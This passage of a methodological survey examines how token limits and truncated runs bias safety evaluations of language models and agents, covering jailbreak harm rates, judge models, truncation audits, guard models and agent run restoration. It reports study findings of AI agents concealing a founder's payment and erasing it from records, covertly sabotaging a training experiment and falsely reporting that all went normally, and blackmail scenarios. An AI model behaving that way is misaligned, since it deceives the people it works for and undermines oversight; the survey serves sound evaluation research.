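The few responses that still hit a high limit may or may not affect the result. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the limit made little difference. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,023 mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and listed the problems it solved at most 10% of the time. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut the truncation rate from 9.6% to 3.2%.

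They then compared the lists from the two limits using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either. The similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.88 for two runs with the same limit, so the limit changed the list no more than chance did. This is probably because a very small model's long attempts at a hard problem usually fail anyway, so counting them as wrong rarely put a problem on the wrong side of the 10% line. The limit may still have affected the model's average accuracy.

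Some responses hit the limit after reaching an outcome. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, fine-tuned two small models to give feedback to dental hygiene students. They set the limit at 1,536 tokens, three times the median response length in the training data. The Granite model never reached it, but two of the three versions of Qwen3-8B did, on 35 of their 400 responses. Nearly all of those 35 gave the feedback and then continued with repeated, unrelated or invented text.

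In cases like these, the outcome is available despite the truncation, so evaluators should score the feedback and separately record that the model failed to stop. They should therefore read a sample of the truncated responses before deciding how to treat them.

Other models just need a much higher token limit to finish most of their responses. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* includes a test of whether models give in when a user insists on a false claim. Microsoft's reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus originally hit the limit on 95.7% of its responses, but on only 8.1% when the limit was raised to about 24,000 tokens. The responses that still hit the limit passed the test 28 percentage points less often than the finished ones, so truncated responses can differ from finished ones even when few are truncated.

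### Whether harmful responses are longer

The same study, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, tested 14 models on harmful requests, many of them rewritten with jailbreak techniques, and collected up to 40 responses per request. A language model judged each response safe or unsafe. For 13 of the 14 models, the judge labelled truncated responses safe less often than finished ones. The exception was phi-4, which almost never hit the limit.

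The table covers the eight models that hit the limit on more than 5% of responses. The last column, the truncation rate multiplied by the gap, is how many percentage points the harm rate would fall if the evaluator dropped the truncated responses.

| Model | Truncated | Gap in share judged safe | Fall in harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.9% | 44 points | 10.1 points |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | 12 points | 1.7 points |
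| Falcon-H1R-7B | 13.8% | 28 points | 3.9 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 12.0% | 40 points | 4.8 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12.0% | 26 points | 3.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 32 points | 3.8 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 11.6% | 25 points | 2.9 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.6% | 22 points | 1.9 points |

The real gaps may be larger. The judge had to label a response unsafe if any part of it would help someone do harm, even if it also contained warnings. If the judge followed this rule, finishing a truncated response could have changed its label from safe to unsafe but not the reverse, so the number of truncated responses labelled unsafe is a minimum. The bias was in the opposite direction on GSM8K, where cutting off a calculation made its score worse than it would have been if finished.

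The figure for Qwen3-30B-A3B is less reliable than the others because the model sometimes produced endless accent marks, which the judge may have misread.

There are two reasons not to conclude that a long response is more dangerous than a short one to the same request. First, the gaps combine all the requests. Some requests, such as those for a detailed story, may lead to both longer responses and more compliance, which alone could produce a gap. Second, the figures measure the length of the whole response, and a reasoning model can reach the limit before it begins to answer. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, had the smallest gap in the table, perhaps because a long trace can come before a refusal as easily as before compliance.

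Longer reasoning made some of the models Ri and colleagues tested comply more often and another refuse more often. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a truncated trace would have ended in a harmful response just because it was long.

Giving every model in a benchmark the same response limit doesn't remove the bias. Suppose two models each comply with 30% of requests, but the first writes harmful responses of about 300 tokens and the second writes about 900. With a 500-token limit, an evaluator who drops truncated responses would find a harm rate of 30% for the first model and close to zero for the second. Even if the judge scores the truncated text, the second model has less room to reach the harmful part.

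*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) recommends matched response budgets, meaning the same number of responses per request. This doesn't make the responses equally long.

### How judges mark truncated text

The measured difference between truncated and finished responses also depends on the judge. DeShong and colleagues gave five language models the same instructions for scoring their dental hygiene coaches' responses. The table compares the 35 truncated responses with the 365 finished ones from the same two versions of Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives the value for truncated responses first. Instruction following and relevance are scored from 0 to 1, and the last column is the share of responses that the judge flagged for invented claims.

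| Judge | Instruction following | Relevance | Flagged for invented claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.27 / 0.96 | 0.44 / 0.98 | 51% / 18% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.63 / 0.99 | 0.63 / 1.00 | 23% / 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.71 / 0.99 | 0.48 / 0.99 | 49% / 32% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.99 | 23% / 20% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.69 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 6% / 4% |

All five judges gave the truncated responses lower marks for instruction following, but the drop ranged from 0.17 for Granite to 0.68 for Claude. Granite rated the truncated responses almost as relevant as the finished ones, while the other four judges rated them much less relevant. Each figure is imprecise because only 35 responses were truncated. But the judges all scored the same texts, so differences in the texts can't explain their disagreement.

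GPT-6.1 Sol rated the truncated responses slightly more complete than the finished ones (0.81 compared with 0.78). DeShong and colleagues regard this as a failure of the judge, but the high rating could be correct, because most of the truncated responses had given their feedback before the repetition began. An evaluator therefore needs to know what was missing from a truncated response before blaming the judge.

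Judges can also fail to return a score. Gemma scored only 30 of the 35 truncated responses for completeness. If the evaluator drops unscored responses, some truncated responses disappear from the results even though the evaluator never chose to exclude responses for being truncated.

These results come from a coaching task, so they don't show how judges treat half-written harmful instructions. An evaluator can test this by cutting finished responses with known verdicts at several points and sending the shortened versions to the judge. If the judge labels most of the shortened harmful responses safe, its labels for truncated responses will understate harm. The test also shows how much of a harmful response the judge needs before it labels the response harmful.

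### What a truncation audit measures

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* uses the product in the last column of the harm table to check whether truncation distorted its results. The paper computes this product for each of nine models on four kinds of test: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following detailed instructions, and resisting users' false claims. It flags a result if the product is at least 0.04, or four percentage points. Of the 36 results, 35 were below this threshold, and the paper concludes that the token limit did not bias its difficulty estimates.

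Let r be the share of responses that are truncated, p_f the pass rate among finished responses and p_t the pass rate that the judge gives to truncated ones. The audit computes r|p_f − p_t|, which is how much the reported pass rate changes if the evaluator drops the labels for truncated responses instead of keeping them. The researchers call this an upper bound on the error from truncation, but it is not one.

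Let π be the share of truncated responses that would have passed if they had continued. The error in the overall pass rate is then

r(π − p_t).

The pass rate among finished responses doesn't appear in this formula, so the gap between the two groups doesn't bound the error. Since π can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the only general bound is the truncation rate, r.

Suppose that 20% of a model's responses hit the limit, and the judge labels 90% of both groups safe. Because the two rates are equal, the product is zero and the model passes the audit. But if every truncated response would have gone on to give harmful instructions, the true share of safe responses is 72%. The audit can't detect this, because those responses were cut off before the harmful part.

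If the researchers had applied the same four-point threshold to the truncation rate, they would have flagged eight of the 36 results instead of one. Five of the eight are for harmful requests. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, the product on harmful requests was 1.7 points, but 14.0% of the responses had hit the limit. The audit therefore can't rule out an error much larger than 1.7 points, though it doesn't show that the error was 14 points.

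The audit also averages over all the requests of one kind, while the study estimates a separate difficulty for each request. A request for a long document could lose most of its responses to the limit even if few responses hit it overall. To protect the difficulty estimates, the researchers would need to check the truncation rate for each request.

A small product is still useful to report because it means the rate would be nearly the same with or without the judge's labels. But both rates could be wrong in the same direction. To find out, the evaluator has to let at least some truncated responses finish, or use the bounds for missing outcomes.

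### Repairing a result without choosing the better one

An evaluator who reruns an evaluation with a higher limit has two results and could report only the more convenient one. To prevent this, Opoku and Banahene logged a rule before their first rerun. The rule fixed the new limit and scoring script and required them to report both results.

They wrote the rule after seeing the first results, so those results could have influenced the decision to rerun. Fixing the trigger in the original plan would have prevented this. But the rule did stop them from discarding either result after seeing both.

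Even after a rerun, a few truncated responses can affect a comparison. SmolLM2 missed the researchers' 1% target, with 12 of its 600 responses hitting the new limit. Eleven of those were responses to rewritten questions, and the other was to a published question. The model appeared to do 3.8 points better on the published wording. If the 11 responses were counted as wrong but would have ended correctly, that advantage would shrink to about one point.

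A truncation rate of up to 1% is reasonable for detecting differences of several points, but it is too high for measuring rare harms. If 0.5% of finished responses are harmful and 1% of all responses hit the limit, the true harm rate could be as high as 1.5%, three times the rate among finished responses. An evaluator should set the acceptable truncation rate well below the smallest harm rate that would change the decision.

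## Do the findings carry over to agents that act in many steps?

The arithmetic of missing outcomes is the same for agents, but predictions from partial runs are harder to trust. An agent calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes hundreds of times in one run. Its continuation probability q therefore depends on what tools and people do after the trace is cut off, as well as on the model's own random draws.

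### New information, early harm and late failures

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed frontier models in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who was closing his company. He asked it to notify investors that there was $180,000 to distribute. Company files showed a $35,000 payment to Marcus and a lawyer's instruction not to send the notice until she had approved the figure.

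Two runs began with GPT-5.5 sending the notice and then diverged. In one, it drafted a reply to an investor that left out the payment, then removed the payment from the company's records. It refused only when Marcus asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In the other, it found stronger evidence about the payment, told the lawyer and warned investors not to rely on the notice. A text monitor that read only the start of these runs would not have had access to what the model later found in the files.

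If a token limit had stopped either run after the notice went out, the evaluator should have recorded harm, whatever the model would have done next. A scorer that looked only at the model's answer about the board minutes would have recorded a refusal.

Sometimes an unfinished run shows that harm occurred but not which type. In another scenario, a simulated AI lab asked models to run a training experiment the models had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, hiding this from the team in 11 and disclosing it in eight. In one of the hidden cases, it swapped a file before the experiment started and reported afterwards that everything had gone normally. If the run had stopped between the swap and the report, an evaluator would have known that the model interfered but not whether it would disclose it. Such a run belongs in the count of interference, with disclosure marked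 as missing.

Agents can also fail late. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave agents 20 chances to either end the run with a small reward or keep waiting for a larger one. Across 84,540 runs, about 6% of agents gave in at the start and about 17% had done so by the end, so a very early cut would have missed most of the failures. Agents gave craving as their reason in 43% of failures in the first six steps but 16% in the last six, when the most common reason was weighing costs and benefits. A text monitor trained on early failures could therefore check for the wrong signs later. The task involved no harm and the models were mostly small or old, so the rates are weak evidence about sabotage.

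### Runs that never reach the test situation

Many safety evaluations hide the tempting situation inside a longer task. In the blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues resampled, the model learns about the affair from company email. An agent that had to find and open those emails itself could run out of budget before reading them. The absence of blackmail in that run would be no evidence about whether the model resists the temptation. An *untested run* is one that ends before the agent meets the situation that the evaluation was built to test.

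Whether an untested run belongs in the denominator depends on the question. Suppose that an evaluator runs an email agent 200 times:

| What happened | Runs | Harm rate once tempted | Harm rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the tempting email and did harm | 12 | harmful | harmful |
| Read it and finished without harm | 98 | harmless | harmless |
| Read it, then hit the limit | 10 | missing | missing |
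| Finished without ever reading it | 50 | left out | harmless |
| Hit the limit before reading it | 30 | left out | missing |

Among the 120 runs in which the model was tempted, the harm rate is between 10.0% (12 / 120) and 18.3% (22 / 120). Across all 200 runs, it is between 6.0% (12 / 200) and 26.0% (52 / 200). An evaluator who counted all 80 untested runs as safe could report 6.0% and give the impression that the model had resisted temptation 188 times.

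The rate once tempted better measures how the model responds to the situation, but comparing it between models can be misleading. If one model reads every email and another reads only a few, the two rates describe different selections of runs. To avoid this, the evaluator can start every run from a saved state just before the tempting email appears, using text the same model wrote in an earlier run.

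Leaving out the runs that can't be judged can reverse a conclusion. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrail software that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions and blocks the dangerous ones. On simulated household tasks, they counted the runs confirmed to be both successful and safe, and reported that count as a share of all runs and as a share of the runs where this could be determined. For an agent based on GPT-5.6 Terra, the guardrail lowered the first figure from 27.5% to 26.0% but raised the second from 29.4% to 31.6%. The second figure rose because fewer runs could be judged with the guardrail, and the two figures imply that the share of such runs fell from about 93% to 82%.

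*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents by government AI institutes from several countries, including tests for fraud and leaks of private information. The testers gave a separate label, "NA", to runs where a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have acted safely. These runs still counted in the denominator of the pass rate, so they lowered it as much as unsafe runs did. In tests with a malicious instruction planted in a file or other tool result, refusing the user's harmless request also counted as a failure. A low pass rate could therefore reflect unsafe actions, technical failures or refusals made before the agent saw the malicious instruction.

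An agent can also use up a large token budget without attempting the task. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reviewed 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 hacking challenges. Each attempt ended when the agent submitted the right answer, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. One model refused repeatedly in at least 30% of its attempts, typically by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers. These transcripts were about 800 messages long. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model was able to solve those tasks. Someone who saw only the length and final score of these transcripts would have thought the model had kept trying and failed.

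### Predicting whether an agent will succeed

In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) predict whether an agent will complete its task, not whether it will cause harm. They aim to save developers the cost of finishing runs whose result is already clear. They train one classifier to predict success and another to predict failure, using finished runs by other agents on the same benchmark. The classifiers use the text and behaviour such as edits, tests, errors and repeated actions. Where a correct solution is available, the classifiers also use a measure of how close the agent has come to it. After each step, the system stops the run if either classifier's probability reaches a fixed threshold, and records the predicted result.

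Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 runs and tested each agent with classifiers that had not trained on it. On TerminalBench, they separately tested agents with an unfamiliar model and agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. At the thresholds they recommend, the results were:

| Benchmark | New to the classifiers | Success predictions correct | Failure predictions correct | Steps saved |
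|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Model | 93.9% | 96.7% | 26.0% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Model | 82.7% | 89.4% | 25.4% |
| TerminalBench | Scaffold | 69.0% | 91.8% | 17.7% |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | Model | none made | 96.6% | 23.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the system stopped about 35% of runs and predicted the result correctly in 95% of those. The agents' measured success rates shifted by only 1.1 percentage points on average. But the system stopped a run only when one of its two classifiers was confident, and it let the other 65% continue. A token limit cuts runs off regardless of that confidence, so an evaluator can't expect 95% accuracy on truncated runs. Those runs may well be the ones in which neither classifier ever became confident.

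The classifiers were tested on agents that weren't in their training data, but the data did include other agents' attempts at most of the same tasks. A new safety evaluation has no earlier attempts to train on. Shi and colleagues say their method isn't meant for a benchmark without earlier runs, and that published scores should still come from complete runs.

The method may also work less well for predicting harm than for predicting failure. An agent that keeps making the same edit and getting the same error is visibly stuck, whereas a harmful run can look ordinary until the agent sends one email. Estimates of harm also need to be more accurate, because an error of one percentage point hardly matters for a success rate of 70% but could double a harm rate of 1%.

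### Predicting whether an agent will do harm

Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, do predict harm. They trained a guard model on 75,180 partial runs from simulated tasks, with safety labels written by GPT-5.5. At each step, the guard writes a short forecast of the rest of the run, uses it to judge whether the run is safe, and blocks actions it considers unsafe. The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent still did harm. They then limited how much of the run the guard could see:

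| Benchmark | No guard | 25% visible | 50% visible | 75% visible | 100% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (planted instructions) | 16.6% | 14.1% | 7.2% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| AgentLAB (attacks over many turns) | 28.8% | 20.0% | 17.3% | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench (unsafe plans) | 84.2% | 49.8% | 27.9% | 15.1% | 7.5% |

With a quarter of the run visible, the guard reduced successful attacks by 15% on AgentDojo, 31% on AgentLAB and 41% on LPS-Bench. With half visible, the reductions were 57%, 40% and 67%. The whole run includes the harmful action, so the last column measures detection more than prediction. As with reasoning traces, nobody can tell what fraction of a run is visible until the run has ended.

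A guard that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so the rate doesn't measure how accurately a guard predicts. On AgentDojo, agents completed 68.0% of harmless tasks with no guard and 63.9% with a guard that saw a quarter of the run, so the guard did little excessive blocking there. The results for the other two benchmarks cover only attacks. Qwen3Guard, another guard in the comparison, let through 33.2% of attacks on LPS-Bench when it saw a quarter of each run and 50.0% when it saw the whole run, although a guard that was recognising danger should not get worse with more evidence.

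Zhao and colleagues tested the link between prediction and safety more directly. They used general-purpose models as predictors, not the guard from *JANUS*, and compared three conditions for agents, which were no predictions, optional predictions and compulsory checks before each eligible action. In digital workplace tasks, compulsory checks raised the safety score of all four models by 3 to 10 points out of 100, while optional predictions lowered it for two of them. In household tasks, compulsory checks raised the rate of confirmed safe success for one model and lowered it for three. Agents with compulsory checks used about six times as many tokens as agents without predictions in the workplace tasks, and about three times as many in the household tasks.

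Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a later action in a recorded run would be risky, looking up to six actions ahead. Several models missed many more of the risky actions when looking more than one action ahead, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most actions were harmless. A truncated run may have hundreds of actions left, and the evaluator also needs the chance of harm anywhere in the remainder, not just the risk of one particular action.

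Guardrails can improve safety scores even when their predictions are useless. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions given to Qwen3.5-27B with irrelevant text, its safety score was 3.5 points higher than with real predictions, but its task completion score was 10.5 points lower. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score was 90.1 and the completion score was 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few opportunities to break a rule. Before using a guardrail to score truncated runs, an evaluator should therefore turn off its blocking and test its predictions against the outcomes of finished runs.

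### What larger token budgets reveal

An agent's token budget often covers what it reads as well as what it writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count input, output and reasoning tokens together in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. By this measure, an agent that rereads a 100,000-token history at every step uses 5 million tokens in 50 steps.

In the cybersecurity part of the joint testing exercise, two unnamed models attempted Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Model F hit the limit on 19% of the tasks it failed, and often used a tool for giving up long before that. Model E hit the limit on about 81% of its failures. Since it solved only about 10% of the tasks, the limit must have cut off roughly 72% of its attempts, and its success rate with unlimited tokens could in principle have been anywhere from 10% to 83%. Doubling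 the limit to 5 million barely changed its success rate. Seah and colleagues concluded that Model E was using its tokens unproductively.

That conclusion applies to budgets up to 5 million tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which covers models released up to April 2026, models solved about 8% of tasks in a suite of hacking challenges only with at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. With budgets below 30 million, no model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In an earlier study of two simulated networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A rerun at twice the original limit can therefore miss abilities that appear at ten times the limit.

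Fixed limits are especially misleading for dangerous capabilities because they cut off the longest tasks first. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, it estimates a horizon of roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so a low limit understates progress between generations. The estimated trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

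Extra tokens don't always help. McFadyen and colleagues found weaker gains on some benchmarks, and on a set of health questions every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. A low token limit also matters less when the tasks are easy for the model. For example, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest challenges in AISI's suite within 2.5 million tokens.

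An evaluator can study many budgets with one set of runs by setting a high limit, not telling the agent about it, and applying lower limits to the logs afterwards. Seah and colleagues did this by counting a task as solved at a lower limit only if the agent had solved it with fewer tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends the same kind of comparison because it holds the model, task and run constant. The method also works for harmful actions if the log records when they took place, but it can't show what happens above the highest limit.

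McFadyen and colleagues also end a run when a judge model finds three or more equivalent answers in a row. These stops depend on how the run is going, so they are not administrative censoring.

Agents also often stop on their own. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, studied two models on difficult software security tasks with a limit of 2,000 steps. More than 90% of runs ended because the agent stopped early. In separate runs, the software prompted the agent to continue, and the average score out of 16 rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for one model and from 3.02 to 5.39 for the other. Progress slowed as the runs went on, though.

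Ending a run when an agent first tries to quit may understate the danger if the evaluator wants to know what the agent can do. But if the aim is to learn what the agent would have done by itself, quitting is the outcome, and prompting it to continue changes the situation. These studies of token budgets measured ability, so they don't show whether agents with more tokens are also more likely to choose a harmful action.

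### How much one unresolved run matters

Agent runs are expensive, so evaluators often have few of them. Lynch and colleagues used 20 per model for each rate they reported, which means a single run changes the rate by five percentage points. In the training experiment, Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly in one run, a rate of 5%. If that run had stopped before the model's silence became clear, the rate could have been 0% or 5%.

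Lynch and colleagues report 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to show sampling error with few runs. For 20 runs, the interval is 0–16% if none are harmful and about 1–24% if one is. Calculating these intervals requires knowing every outcome. If one run is harmful and another is unresolved, a cautious evaluator can use a range of about 1–30%, from the lower end of the interval for one harmful run to the upper end for two.

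Sampling continuations of the unresolved run can narrow this range. If 20% of them end in harm, the run adds one percentage point to the estimated rate instead of zero or five. This doesn't reduce the sampling error from having only 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models.

### Restoring an agent's environment

To continue an agent's run, the evaluator has to restore both the transcript and the agent's environment, including files, running programs, inboxes, account permissions and the simulated time. Since nobody knows in advance where a run will stop, the software should save this state after every tool call. If the limit interrupts a call, the evaluator should check the environment for effects the transcript didn't record. For example, an email may already be in the outbox.

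The evaluator must also restore exactly what the model could see, which may be less than the full transcript. In AISI's hacking tests, the software passed earlier messages back to the model but left out its earlier reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues' software replaced older messages with a summary once the history exceeded 130,000 tokens. Continuing such a run from the complete transcript would give the model information it no longer had.

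Tools need to behave consistently too. Some of the datasets in the joint testing exercise used a language model to imitate tools, so the same call could return different results. Seah and colleagues wrote those tools by hand instead, giving up some flexibility to make the tests comparable across languages. Recording the original results isn't enough, because a continuation may include calls that weren't in the original run.

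Repeatability matters most before the cut. If a tool's later results would naturally vary, they should also vary between continuations, because q averages over what could happen next. In simulations like Lynch and colleagues', where an auditing model runs the scenario, the evaluator needs to restore the instructions and history of both the agent and the auditing model.

An evaluator can test a restored environment by returning to a point partway through a finished run, repeating the recorded tool calls and comparing the results with the log. Any unexpected difference suggests that the evaluator failed to save something.

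Estimating q requires letting the restored run continue to an outcome, not just checking the next action. Zhao and colleagues tried each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent the verified result. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score was 84.7, almost the same as the 85.1 with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs.

When the evaluator can afford to continue only a random sample of the stopped runs, a method from *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* can correct for the rest. It continues the sampled runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where the agent can't affect real systems. The method was designed to predict how long tasks take, but its correction also works for harm. For each stopped run, the estimate is

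ρ + R(Y − ρ)/π,

where ρ is a monitor's predicted probability of harm, π is the chance that the evaluator continues the run, R is 1 if the evaluator does continue it and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if the continuation ends in harm. On average, this equals q even if the monitor is wrong, as long as the evaluator chooses the runs at random and the monitor made its predictions beforehand.

Suppose a monitor gives 20 of 100 stopped runs a 0.5 probability of harm and the other 80 a probability of 0, for a total of ten expected harmful runs. The evaluator continues each run with probability 0.25. The sample happens to include eight of the 20 suspicious runs. Four of them end in harm, and no other continued run does. Dividing four by 0.25 gives an estimate of 16 harmful runs, which is too high because the sample included so many suspicious runs. The corrected estimate is 10 + (4 − 8 × 0.5) / 0.25 =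 10.

The correction fails if some runs can't be continued at all. If the software saved no usable state for runs that crashed or filled the disk, those runs could not be selected, and their missing outcomes can only be bounded.
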